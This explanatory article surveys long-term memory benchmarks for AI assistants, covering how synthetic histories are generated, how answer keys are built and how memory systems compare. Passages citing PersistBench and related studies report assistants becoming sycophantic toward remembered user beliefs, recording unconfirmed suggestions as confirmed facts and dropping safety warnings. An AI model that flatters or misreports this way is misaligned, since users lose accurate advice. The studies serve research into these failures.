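# Benchmarks for the long-term memory and consistency of AI assistants, and how they differ from real use

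## What a long-term memory benchmark measures

A long-term memory benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI assistant can use, in one conversation, what its user told it in earlier ones. Researchers give the assistant a record of past conversations, ask it something that depends on that record, and compare the reply with an answer they chose beforehand. A session is one continuous conversation with its date, and the history is all of a user's sessions up to the test, in order. This work goes back to about 2021 and has since become more important commercially. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a rebuilt version, says the feature now has to serve hundreds of millions of users over several years.

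### Why a model keeps nothing between sessions

A large language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, works from its weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and from the text it receives with each request. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* therefore calls the interface stateless, meaning that developers send the full conversation every time. OpenAI also tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless". Even within a single chat, the model can use the first message when answering the tenth only because the software has sent the first nine again. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their own servers, but this changes only where it is kept, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

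A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). Software outside the model, called the memory system, keeps some information from past sessions and selects what to put in the window when a new session starts. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also covers research on memory inside the model, in its weights and temporary states, but the large consumer assistants depend mainly on text kept outside it.

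The simplest way to let a model use past conversations is to have it reread the whole history. Benchmark designers use this approach, without a memory system, as a comparison called the full-history baseline. *EngramaBench* (April 2026), which tests the baseline against more structured kinds of memory, describes it as "surprisingly strong". It is also expensive. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran an AI diary companion for four months and found that sessions with all earlier messages in the context window used 22 times as many input tokens as sessions with only a summary.

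A second remedy replaces the history with a summary or a list of facts, which the software rewrites as sessions accumulate and includes in the model's input each time. ChatGPT's first memory feature used such a list. This keeps the notes short but loses whatever the summarizer leaves out. The third remedy, retrieval, keeps the original passages and searches them for the few that seem relevant to the user's latest message. Products combine these methods. Claude saves notes by topic and, for paying users, can also search past chats, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

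### One fact, from March to July

Suppose a user asks in March about meals on a long flight and mentions a nut allergy in passing. In July, the user asks for a dessert recipe. For the recipe to be safe, the memory system must have stored the allergy and must retrieve it, and the model must use it.

Storing is difficult because the software chooses what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls this the write-before-query barrier. A summary of the March session might well record the destination and drop the allergy. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two commercial assistants in August 2024. Coze often failed to record facts that users had revealed indirectly, and ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the conversation went on. Both products may have changed in the more than two years since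 then. A company may also leave a fact out on purpose. By default, Anthropic does not save health topics to Claude's memory, so a nut allergy may never be saved unless the user turns that setting on, although a search of past chats could still find it.

The software can also store too much. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited how two personal agents stored proposals that they had made and the user had never acknowledged. Of the proposals that reached the memory store, 86 to 100% were recorded as confirmed facts. For example, if an assistant suggested in March that a user also avoid sesame and got no answer, by July it could be treating the user as allergic to sesame when they are not.

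Retrieval can miss a fact that is in the store. If a user mentioned a dietary restriction while discussing airline meals, a later request for a dessert recipe may share no words with that remark, and a similarity search may return five earlier conversations about cake instead. The risk grows with the store because similar entries accumulate, such as a friend's allergy or a recipe for a colleague who avoids gluten. A system that shows the model all its notes every time avoids this problem because it doesn't need to search.

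The last step can fail even when the allergy is in the context window. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a conceptual paper without measurements, uses almost the same example, in which a food allergy disclosed in session 1 should govern meal planning in session 5. Sumida and colleagues recorded a real but harmless case. A user told the assistant they planned to relax with music it had recommended days earlier. The model (GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model) had the entire history in its context window but gave a pleasant, generic reply. When the researchers asked it directly which artists it had recommended, it named them.

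These failures all look the same to the user, who gets a recipe with almonds. Zhu and colleagues separate them by asking the same question under three conditions. The system first runs unchanged. The researchers then replace its search with a perfect search of its own store, and finally give the model the original passages from the history. If the answer becomes right in the second condition, the search was at fault. If it becomes right only in the third, the system did not store the fact intact, so a better search would not help. An answer that stays wrong in all three points to a problem with how the model used what it read.

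### The standard test item

Wu and colleagues gave the usual test a compact form, which also fits many other benchmarks. An item consists of four parts, (S, q, t_q, a). The history is

S = [(t_1, S_1), (t_2, S_2), …, (t_N, S_N)],

where S_i is a session and t_i its date, running from the earliest to the latest. The question q comes at a time t_q later than t_N, so the whole history lies in the past when the user asks. The last part, a, is the correct answer: a short phrase or, for open-ended questions, a description of what a good reply would contain. The answers to all items together form the answer key.

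The system receives the sessions one at a time. After each session S_i, it uses a rule U to update its memory M, so that M_new = U(M_old, S_i). When the question q arrives, a second rule R selects what the model reads, and the model answers from q and R(M, q). The three remedies differ only in these rules. In the full-history baseline, U appends each session unchanged and R returns everything. In a summary system, U condenses the history and R returns the whole summary. In retrieval, U stores passages and R selects a few. The score is the share of items on which a grader, often another language model, accepts the answer.

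The allergy can be tested with two different items. In one, q is "What am I allergic to?" and a is "nuts". In the other, q is "Can you give me a dessert recipe for Saturday?" and a is a description, "the reply proposes a dessert without nuts". The first item is an example of direct question answering, which asks outright for a fact from an earlier session. This format dominates the field. *UTILMEM* (2026) describes the development of these benchmarks as largely the refinement of one format, factual questions about histories of many sessions. LongMemEval has some items like the recipe request, but *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that they too depend on facts someone stated in the conversation, so they don't cover habits the user never mentioned.

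Within that format, LongMemEval covers five abilities. Information extraction means finding a single detail, and multi-session reasoning means combining several, for instance to count the desserts the user has baked since March. Knowledge updates involve facts that change, as when the user reports in May that a doctor has ruled out almonds as a trigger. Temporal reasoning requires using the dates. Abstention means the assistant should say it does not know when asked about something the user never mentioned, such as a shellfish allergy.

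### Memory and consistency

All of these items measure memory, meaning whether information is available when the assistant needs it and whether it is current. Users also want consistency, which means the assistant gives compatible answers and behaves similarly across sessions unless something relevant has changed. Natangelo's framework separates the two, listing memory as one requirement alongside steady goals, lasting self-correction, stable positions and style, and a stable role.

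An assistant with good memory can still behave inconsistently. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) put short lists of remembered facts directly into the prompts of 18 models, so the models didn't have to store or search for them, and then asked questions that those facts should not have influenced. The median model let memories from an unrelated area of life distort its answer in 53% of cases. When the list contained the user's beliefs or traits, the median model deferred to them in 97% of cases. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for prompts that provoke such failures. On a third set of questions, where the memories did help, a model's success was only weakly related to how well it avoided these failures. Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories, while GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates. *Interaction Context Often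 Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% rise in overly agreeable answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A perfectly accurate memory can also do harm. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday decisions, such as where to run a generator at a house with an attached garage. Without a stored preference, 4 to 16% of answers left out something critical to the decision. With "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory, the rate rose for every model, to between 12 and 64%. Brevity alone does not explain the loss, since the model with the highest rate once kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer. A memory test would give these answers full marks, because the preference was real and the assistant applied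 it. But a user who got the warning before stating the preference might not get it afterwards.

An assistant with no memory can also be entirely consistent, offering the same almond cake every month. And an assistant can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to memory. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked the scores chatbots gave the same political items over several weeks and found day-to-day shifts that a quiz about past sessions would not have detected. The shifts most likely occurred because the order of the items in the prompt had changed, and Mistral's chatbot drifted further after a change to its system in the middle of the month.

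An assistant must stay consistent but also update what it remembers when the facts change. If the user's nut allergy turns out to be a misdiagnosis, an assistant that keeps ruling out nuts commits an update failure: it acts on a fact that later events have made out of date. These two requirements conflict. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) found that the models that adapted most strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift in their opinions, while the models that kept closest to the facts missed legitimate changes in what the user believed.

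### What a test imitates and what it drops

A benchmark that runs in an afternoon cannot contain months of use, so its designers choose which features of those months to imitate.

Real users change, often without saying so. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports that people who talked to AI companions described the AI treating old details as current. These included a cold from weeks before and, in a role-play, a character's poor school grades, which the AI brought up again even though they had improved over two years of story time. A benchmark can script such a change, but someone then has to decide exactly when the old fact expires so that the answer key can specify the correct response.

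Real use is also irregular, with three sessions in one day and then none for a month. Date stamps imitate these gaps fairly well, because a model in a plain text conversation has few other ways to tell how much time has passed. But they don't imitate changes to the product during the gaps, such as a company replacing the model or rebuilding the memory system. When Anthropic moved users to a new version of Claude's memory in 2026, it let them export the old version until September 9 in case anything had been lost in the move.

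The July request gives no sign that an earlier session matters. A direct question removes that difficulty because it makes clear that there is something to recall. A benchmark can instead test for natural integration, where the assistant uses remembered information in an ordinary reply without being quizzed. In practice, users rarely refer to memory explicitly. Sumida and colleagues detected memory-related moments in 1.4% of user turns, whereas four earlier benchmarks attach test questions to between 15 and 24%. Sumida's detector looked for overt signals such as "As I mentioned before", so it would have missed the dessert request, and memory probably matters more often than the 1.4% suggests.

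Finally, the assistant's own replies influence the rest of the conversation. The user who wanted to relax to the recommended music had that plan only because the assistant had recommended it. Most benchmarks leave out this influence by using a fixed transcript, a history written in advance without the assistant being tested. This is possible because a developer can send a model earlier replies that it didn't write. Scores are then comparable because every system gets the same history, but the benchmark doesn't test how a system handles the results of its own advice.

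The conversation histories in these benchmarks have grown much longer. Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, released Multi-Session Chat, in which paid workers played two acquaintances over up to five short sessions, pretending that hours or days had passed between them. At the time, leading chat models read only 128 tokens at once. GapChat, a 2023 dataset described in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026), extended the simulated gaps to range from minutes to years. LoCoMo, from 2024, has about 27 sessions per user spread over some two months. LongMemEval has about 48 in its standard version and 500 in its larger one, which contains around 1.5 million tokens. The timelines of Zhu and colleagues can run to about 240 sessions. Scoring also changed, from measuring how well a model predicted the next message to asking questions with right and wrong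 answers. In nearly all the recent benchmarks, language models wrote much or all of the conversation, and the passage of months is simulated only with dates.

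## How months of conversation are generated

Benchmark designers need a record of what was true of the user on each date, because they build the answer key from it. A language model told to make up six months of chat in one go would not produce that record, so designers settle some of the facts first and have models write the conversation around them. LoCoMo starts from a timeline of events, LongMemEval from the questions, and HorizonBench, a newer benchmark, from a set of preferences that changes over the months.

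### Writing from a timeline

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between pairs of invented people. Each speaker has a persona, which is a few statements about who the person is. A model expanded each persona into a temporal event graph, which lists dated events in the person's life and links causes to effects. For example, a speaker might lose a job in January and therefore start a training course in February.

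Two language models then play the speakers and talk to each other over many sessions. Each has its persona, its timeline and a memory module that retrieves relevant remarks from earlier sessions, so a speaker can ask about something from weeks before. The models can also send each other pictures and comment on them. According to LoCoMo's project page, human annotators then filter and edit the conversations so that the speakers stay consistent and the talk matches the timelines. The timelines also serve as the correct answers in a separate task, where a model summarizes what happened in a speaker's life. Some errors in the answer key for LoCoMo's questions remained after the editing.

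One weakness of this method is that a memory module helps write the conversations used to test memory. When the module fails to retrieve a remark, the speaker is unlikely to return to it unless an editor adds the reference, so LoCoMo may have fewer callbacks to small details than a real conversation between friends. Wu and colleagues also noted a simpler limitation when they introduced LongMemEval, which is that neither speaker is an assistant. A system tested on LoCoMo has to remember a conversation between two other people, without the long requests and replies typical of a chat with an assistant.

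The name LoCoMo refers to two different sets of conversations. The first version of the LoCoMo paper, from February 2024, describes 50 conversations that average 300 turns and 9,000 tokens over up to 35 sessions. For the conference version later that year, the team kept only the longest ones, as Maharana explained on GitHub (as adymaharana). This left ten conversations, which researchers now generally use. *ContextFact* (November 2026) tests on these ten, with 1,540 questions after excluding the adversarial ones. But *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (June 2026) still describes LoCoMo as 50 conversations of about 300 turns. Two papers that report a "LoCoMo score" can therefore describe different data, and a paper that describes 50 conversations may not have tested on all 50.

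### Writing from the question

Wu and colleagues wrote the questions before the conversations. They first listed 164 attributes of a user's life, such as bedtime and aquarium keeping, under five headings: demographics, lifestyle, situation, life events and belongings. For each attribute, Llama 3 70B wrote a paragraph of invented personal facts, and models then proposed questions and answers based on such paragraphs. The models produced about 1,000 questions of each type. Human experts kept about 5% and rewrote them until they were hard enough, so the final 500 questions are largely human work based on model-generated material.

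The experts then broke each answer into evidence statements, the separate facts a system needs to answer the question, and dated those whose timing mattered. For each statement, two copies of the model held a separate session of up to ten rounds. The copy playing the user was told to reveal the fact indirectly. For example, a user who bought a new car last month asks for help with car insurance and mentions the purchase along the way. This copy was also told to write one or two simple sentences per message and not to thank the assistant, on the grounds that real users rarely write much. The copy playing the assistant had no special instructions.

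Annotators then checked every evidence session and edited roughly 70% of them. They made sure that each session contained its own fact, included none that belonged to other sessions, and ended naturally. They also rewrote expressions of time, which the models tended to phrase too formally, and moved the evidence to different points in the session, though most of it still comes near the beginning. In a few sessions the model playing the user had started to behave like the assistant, and the annotators discarded those they couldn't repair.

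At this point a question has between one and six evidence sessions, far too few for a long history, so software adds unrelated sessions as filler. It shuffles the evidence sessions in among them and gives every session a date. A quarter of the filler comes from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and another quarter from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written chats. Wu and colleagues generated the remaining half from other attributes in their list. If the evidence has fixed dates, the software arranges the filler around them. Otherwise it gives all the sessions random dates in May 2023, which comes to about 16 conversations a day in the 500-session version.

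This method lets a researcher add any amount of filler without changing the correct answer, because the filler has nothing to do with the question. They can then ask the same question with the standard history of about 115,000 tokens or with the much larger one, and any difference in the score comes from the extra material.

A single "user" in the resulting history might have two occupations and live in two countries, because the sessions don't all describe the same person. The ShareGPT chats come from many people with different jobs, families and interests. For the generated sessions, the model wrote each background paragraph separately, with nothing to make them describe the same person. Wu and colleagues excluded conflicts that would spoil the question being asked, but did not try to make the other sessions agree with each other.

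Using other people's conversations as filler hardly matters when the task is to find a stated fact in a large amount of text, because most of a real history is also irrelevant to any given question. It matters more for memory systems that build up a picture of the user, because the filler doesn't describe one coherent person. Such a system might treat a stranger's remark about their job as an update and overwrite what it had stored about the user. Random filler also contains few repeated or similar mentions of a subject. In a real history, a person who buys a car will probably mention it again when it needs repairs or when they plan a trip, which gives the system more chances to learn the fact. They may also discuss a previous car or a partner's car, which makes the right fact harder to retrieve.

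### Writing from a hidden state

A third method keeps one person throughout and makes that person change. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, revised in November 2026, describe each user by a list of K preferences. At conversation t, the user's state is

u_t = (v_(t,1), v_(t,2), …, v_(t,K)),

where each v is the current value of one preference, such as how the user likes emotional support to be structured. The state stays the same from one conversation to the next unless a life event changes it. The generator first produces the whole sequence of states and then writes each conversation from the state at that time. A model under test receives only the conversations, and never the list.

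The generator stores the preferences in a graph together with the user's persona, social connections and past events. Links represent dependence. For example, a dietary preference affects the choice of restaurant, which affects plans with friends. When a life event occurs, the generator leaves the preferences unchanged in 85% of cases. In the other 15%, it selects two to five linked preferences, and a language model invents one event that could plausibly change them all, with a new value and a reason for each. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new values.

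Ordinary conversations make up most of the six months. Each starts from an occasion, such as rehearsing for a debate, and the generator avoids repeating earlier ones. A model outlines which preferences will come up and in what order, then writes the messages turn by turn. The outline allows the assistant in the transcript to act only on preferences the user has already expressed. When a preference hasn't been mentioned for 30 days, the generator can add a moment where a good reply depends on it, and that moment becomes a candidate question.

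In an example from Li and colleagues, the user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she responds well to comforting stories. A fire at the restaurant follows in October and a national heritage award in November, and by then the generator has changed her preferred form of support to a step-by-step plan. On the evening before a radio debate in December, she asks for a "confidence jolt". All five possible replies suit the moment, but only the one with three concrete steps counts as correct. One of the wrong options is a story that would have pleased her in September. Items like this are hard for current models. The best of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested got 52.8% right on the whole benchmark.

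Li and colleagues tested on 60 items whether people would draw the same conclusions as the generator. Three annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. A majority chose the generator's value on 52 items, and all three did on 42. That is far above chance, so the changes are not arbitrary. But the generator's value is a fair answer only if the conversation leads a reader to it, and on the other eight items most annotators did not choose it, even with the evidence directly in front of them.

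Li and colleagues used three different models to generate 57,390 conversations for 360 users, or about 159 per user, a little under one a day. The mix of topics follows earlier research on AI companions. Emotional support makes up 26% of the conversations, collaborative storytelling 26% and romantic conversations 22%. A typical HorizonBench user therefore resembles someone using a companion app more than someone asking an assistant for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

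### Checking the rate of change against real people

Most designers choose a number for how often a life event changes what a simulated person wants. Li and colleagues measured it in real people, which none of the nine other benchmarks in their comparison did. They recruited 160 people and gave them seven surveys, about two weeks apart, over 13 weeks. In every survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about spicy food, crowds and risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they expected to have in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect and rated those as well. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six again. The study produced 83,024 ratings.

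Of the planned events, 470 took place or were under way by the next survey and had complete ratings. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of its six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of the events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The generator's setting of 15% lies inside that interval. They give the large average shift as their reason for having the generator replace an old preference with a clearly different one instead of adjusting it slightly.

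The 17.5% depends heavily on the three-point threshold. With a one-point threshold, 69.6% of events changed preferences, and with a four-point threshold, only 6.6% did. Three points is a sensible choice for a benchmark about large changes. But people don't answer a survey identically every time, and the calculation makes no deduction for ratings that would have moved anyway, which pushes the figure up. Participants also picked preferences they already expected the event to affect, which raises it further.

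Other differences could push it the other way. The participants rated experiences they had planned, while the generator's instructions call for a "significant life event", with examples that include a fire and a promotion to chief executive. Such events might change people's preferences more often than 17.5% of the time. The participants were also an unusual group, as nearly all were under 40, 80% were single, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training. The 15% setting still has better support than a guess, but the narrow interval reflects only sampling uncertainty, not uncertainty about whether these people and events resemble the ones in the benchmark.

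The study provides a basis for setting how often preferences change and, more loosely, by how much. A shift of 3.64 points on a scale doesn't translate exactly into a switch from stories to action plans, and the 52 survey items are about daily life, not the style of an assistant's replies. The study also didn't record any conversations with an assistant, so it provides no evidence on whether people would tell an assistant about a fire at their restaurant, how soon a new preference would show in what they ask for, or what words they would use.

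These omissions affect the results. In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept the events and questions fixed and rewrote only the passages where users express preferences, which the generator writes without drawing on human data. The share of models' wrong answers that matched the outdated preference, one of the benchmark's main measures, rose from 38.2% with the original wording to 49.7% when users stated their preferences openly and 58.8% when they only hinted at them.

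### The case for synthetic histories

Privacy is one objection to using real conversations instead. Months of someone's chats are likely to cover their health, money and work, along with relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. But other researchers need to read a benchmark to check its scores. Even with survey data, Li and colleagues released participants' demographics only as group totals and suppressed any category with fewer than five people. Collections such as ShareGPT reduce the problem by publishing single chats, but these don't follow one person for months.

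Li and colleagues put more weight on a different argument, which would hold even if every user gave consent. A log of conversations doesn't record when a fact stopped being true. A real user might mention a nut allergy in March and ask for an almond croissant recipe in May. A doctor may have ruled out the allergy in April, or the croissants may be for a friend, and the log would be the same in both cases. In the notation above, a single history fits several sequences of states, so the history alone isn't enough to determine the correct answer. A generator avoids this problem by starting from the states.

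Synthetic data also saves labor and gives researchers control. A HorizonBench history averages 163,000 tokens, about the length of a 400-page book, and writing a reliable answer key for a real log of that size would require reading all of it. Researchers can also rerun a generated user's six months with the same events and different wording, as Li and colleagues did, which is impossible with a real person.

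The argument about missing dates is sound for existing logs but weaker against real data in general, because researchers can ask people what has changed. Li and colleagues did so every two weeks and obtained a dated record of changing preferences. A similar study could also save the participants' conversations with an assistant over the same period. The obstacle is that such studies produce few events. In thirteen weeks, Li and colleagues collected 470 usable events from 160 people, and about 82 of those events changed preferences by the definition above. A generator can produce that many in a small fraction of the time.

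### How realistic the conversations are

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much realism the generated text loses. LongMemEval gives some indication, since its annotators found that seven in ten sessions needed changes. People could still make such edits for 500 questions, but hardly for the 57,390 conversations in HorizonBench. In early annotation rounds on HorizonBench, annotators also found possible replies that stated the hidden state, such as "your spontaneity tolerance is at 0.6". Li and colleagues fixed this before release. They then had three annotators rate 4,235 of the 4,245 items in the finished version, and the annotators judged the flow of the conversation realistic in 99.7% of the individual ratings. These yes-or-no ratings show that nothing was glaringly wrong, but not how close the text comes to real chat, because the annotators rated no real chats for comparison.

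The model that writes the histories also affects the results. When OpenAI's o3 wrote them, 38.2% of wrong answers were the outdated preference, compared with 25.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 24.6% when Gemini 3 Flash did. Errors spread evenly over the four wrong options would give 25%. Real users don't all write alike either, and using several models at least reveals that the writer can make a difference.

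*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) directly compares generated chats with real ones. The generated chats are workplace group chats in which several people and an assistant share a channel. The generator uses a graph of projects, topics, phases and users to choose who writes next and to whom, and GPT-5 writes the message. Because long stretches of such chat tend to become repetitive, the generator gives each phase of a project a list of distinct issues to discuss and keeps a running summary of what the group has decided.

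Yang and colleagues also added flaws to keep the text from being "artificially clean". About 5% of messages contain a mistake, outdated information or a drift off topic. A quarter of replies express disagreement, and about a fifth of messages have typos, fragments or self-corrections. In about 5% of eligible project phases, the group reverses an earlier decision, and these reversals are used for questions about changed facts. The rates are settings in the generator's code and, unlike HorizonBench's rate of preference change, don't come from a study of people.

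The researchers compared their synthetic chats with a month of their own real group chats and with chats that a model wrote from a single prompt. GPT-5 scored all of them out of five for naturalness, coherence, diversity, relevance to context, momentum and engagingness, with scores averaged over ten runs. Their synthetic chats matched the real ones on most of the six measures and clearly beat the single-prompt chats. This is good evidence that building a structure first produces better text than asking for everything at once.

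GPT-5's scores are much weaker evidence that the chats are realistic, because GPT-5 was grading its own writing and may favor text that resembles its own. Several of the measures also reward good conversation more than lifelike conversation. Momentum, for instance, means progress toward a goal, and real colleagues often make little progress. Two chats can get the same momentum score and still differ in features that matter for memory, such as how often people repeat a fact, how vaguely they refer back to it and whether they announce that it has changed. The real chats came from the researchers themselves and covered a single month of group discussion, so they are a poor guide to one person's private use of an assistant over half a year. A better test would ask the same memory systems questions about real and synthetic chats and check whether the systems rank in the same order on both.

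## How long the history is: sessions, tokens and elapsed time

A generated history's length can be measured in sessions, text or calendar time, and each affects an assistant differently. With each new session, the memory system can rewrite its notes and may damage them. The amount of text determines whether the model can read everything at once and how much that costs. Calendar time determines which facts and plans have expired. A person who asks for one recipe a month for two years produces very little text, while a programmer who pastes in code all day can produce a million tokens in a few weeks.

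Two benchmarks have extended the range considerably. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a set of 100 generated conversations between a user and an assistant, the longest of which run to 10 million tokens. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed ten invented users over 15 simulated months. Its histories are logs of what the users did in 16 apps, such as email, shopping and fitness apps, rather than conversations.

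| Benchmark | Histories | Sessions per history | Tokens per history | Simulated span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 50 at first, now usually the longest 10 | about 19 in the 50, about 27 in the 10 | about 9,200 in the 50 | a few months |
| LongMemEval S (standard) | 500 | about 48 | about 115,000 | one month by default |
| LongMemEval M (larger) | 500 | 500 | about 1.5 million | one month by default |
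| HorizonBench | 360 | about 159 | about 163,000 | six months |
| BEAM | 100, in four sizes | no session count; 144 to 10,435 user messages | 128,000 to 10 million | varies by conversation |
| DynamicMem | 10 | no sessions; about 1,772 app events | about 2.2 million | 15 months |

The averages for LoCoMo's original 50 conversations come from *MemArena* (2026), which compares benchmarks by the amount of text per user per day. A HorizonBench user exchanges about 900 tokens a day with the assistant, and a DynamicMem user generates about 4,800. EverMemBench, a workplace benchmark, has only 68 per employee. *MemArena* gives no rate for LongMemEval because LongMemEval's designers published none, but the benchmark's default span of one month implies about 48,000 tokens a day in the larger version.

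*ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) estimates that an hour of chat a day for four weeks produces about 100,000 tokens. At that rate, LongMemEval M has more than 13 hours of chat per day, and HorizonBench about a quarter of an hour. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) describes simulated users with 15 to 32 months of history but only 126,000 to about a million tokens. The number of months a benchmark covers is therefore a poor guide to how much a system has to remember.

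### When the model can read everything

A memory system is useful only if it does something that rereading the whole history doesn't. Rereading a short history takes little compute and is accurate, so a high score on a short history is weak evidence that the memory system works well. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a test in which simple file operations reached 74% on LoCoMo, matching or beating specialized memory systems.

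Whether a history counts as short depends on the model. In 2024, reading 115,000 tokens was a hard test in itself. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 87.0% of LongMemEval's questions correctly when it received only the sessions containing the evidence, but 60.6% when it received the full 115,000-token history.

Pakhomov and colleagues measured how the comparison changes as a history grows. Their benchmark, ConvoMem, has 75,336 questions about invented users in office jobs, with histories of 2 to 300 conversations. The evidence for each question is in one to six messages. Some questions ask for a fact or a preference, and others depend on a connection that isn't stated in the conversations. For example, the assistant should suggest a restful weekend to a user who mentioned a broken ankle a week earlier. The researchers compared the full-history baseline, using Google's Gemini 2.5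 models, with Mem0, a commercial retrieval-based memory system.

The baseline, which read the entire history, was more accurate than Mem0 at every length tested. On facts about the user, the baseline started near 95% and Mem0 at 77.5%, and Mem0 stayed 15 to 25 points behind up to 300 conversations. On preferences, the baseline scored 77 to 90% and Mem0 30 to 45%. The difference was greatest when an answer required several facts. When a question required combining six facts from a history of 300 conversations, the baseline was right about 83% of the time and Mem0 25%.

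The baseline depended on a capable enough model. On unstated connections at 300 conversations, the mid-sized Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.5%, close to the larger Pro's 65.8%, but the small Flash Lite scored only 39.8%.

Pakhomov and colleagues conclude that an assistant doesn't need retrieval for roughly its first 150 conversations and can reread them instead. They consider rereading the best choice for about 30 conversations and workable but increasingly expensive up to 150. The limit comes from cost and speed, since rereading never lost its lead in accuracy. At 300 conversations, rereading took 23 seconds and cost 8 to 9 cents per answer, up to 95 times as much as Mem0, which answered in 3 to 7 seconds.

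For histories of 150 to 300 conversations, they suggest a compromise: a model extracts relevant information from blocks of ten conversations, and a further request produces the answer from those extracts. At 300 conversations, this method scored 70.8% on questions with one unstated connection, compared with 63.5% for rereading, but it scored 57.7% compared with 65.5% when the answer needed two pieces of evidence. Beyond 300 conversations, they expect retrieval to be the practical choice despite its errors.

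These thresholds reflect one memory system and the models and prices of 2025. They are also hard to apply elsewhere because conversations vary in length. A history of 150 conversations comes to about 154,000 tokens at HorizonBench's average length and about 450,000 at LongMemEval M's. ConvoMem's conversations are long, at 80 to 120 messages each, so a user who asks quick questions could have well over 150 conversations before rereading them became expensive.

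### A ranking that reversed in nine weeks

Short histories can also lead developers to choose the wrong memory system. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, compared five designs on invented users, whose chats and emails a model had written from a script of dated facts. The designs were:

- **Budgeted notes.** A model keeps a page of notes with a maximum size and deletes entries when the page is full.
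- **Similarity search.** The system stores any number of records and retrieves those most similar to the question.
- **Graph store.** The system stores people, things and facts as linked entries, each with its source, and retrieves the entries connected to the names in the question.
- **Rule-based hybrid.** Fixed rules turn the graph into a page of notes.
- **Layered hybrid.** A model writes the page of notes from the graph and a record of dated events, and the system adds further facts from the graph for each question.

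Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers. In a first test with 14 users and short histories, the layered hybrid scored 96.8%, the budgeted notes 94.2%, the graph 93.2%, similarity search 91.0% and the rule-based hybrid 89.5%. Reading the full history scored 97.9%, so the test gave no accuracy-based reason to prefer any of the memory systems.

Spencer then tested every system except the rule-based hybrid on six new users with nine weeks of history. The systems answered 108 questions three times each at weeks 3, 6 and 9, using only the history up to that point.

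| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeted notes | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Similarity search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph store | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Layered hybrid | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full-history baseline | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The budgeted notes led the other memory systems at week 3 but were 12 points behind the graph by week 9, because the system had deleted old entries to stay within its limit. On questions about the earliest facts, the notes fell from 96% to 72%, while the graph, which has no such limit, rose from 94% to 100%. The full-history baseline got 160 of 162 answers to these questions right across the three dates, so age alone had not made the facts harder to use.

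Similarity search had unlimited storage and kept its old records, but its score on early facts still dropped from 89% to 70% as newer entries on similar subjects displaced the older ones in the search results. Losses on early facts are easy to miss in an overall score. The budgeted notes lost only 2.8 points overall, because most questions didn't concern old facts.

The graph gained 14.5 points between weeks 3 and 9, though some of that may have come from easier questions, since the full-history baseline gained 6.5 points over the same period. The reversal remained when DeepSeek V3.2, a model from another company, regraded every answer. It appeared for five of the six users under the original grader and for all six under the second, but six users is a very small sample.

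It is less clear whether the layered hybrid is more accurate than rereading the full history. At week 9, the hybrid beat the full-history baseline by 93.2% to 88.9% under the original grader, but when DeepSeek graded the answers, the baseline led by 272 correct answers to 260 out of 324. Spencer, who has released the layered design as software, reports that neither was clearly more accurate. However, the hybrid read only about half as many tokens per question.

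Although these histories cover nine weeks, they contain only about 5,200 tokens each, a little over half the average in LoCoMo's original set. The model received about 1,200 tokens of budgeted notes per question, so the system had to discard most of the history. A product with room for more notes would start losing old facts later, while a talkative user would make it lose them sooner. The study is good evidence that a size limit can reverse a ranking, but developers can't use it to predict how many weeks that will take.

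### Histories of a million tokens and more

BEAM was designed to include conversations too long for a model to reread. The conversations cover 19 subject areas, including coding, mathematics, health and travel. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. For the longest conversations, a model wrote ten linked plans so that later parts of the story follow from earlier ones.

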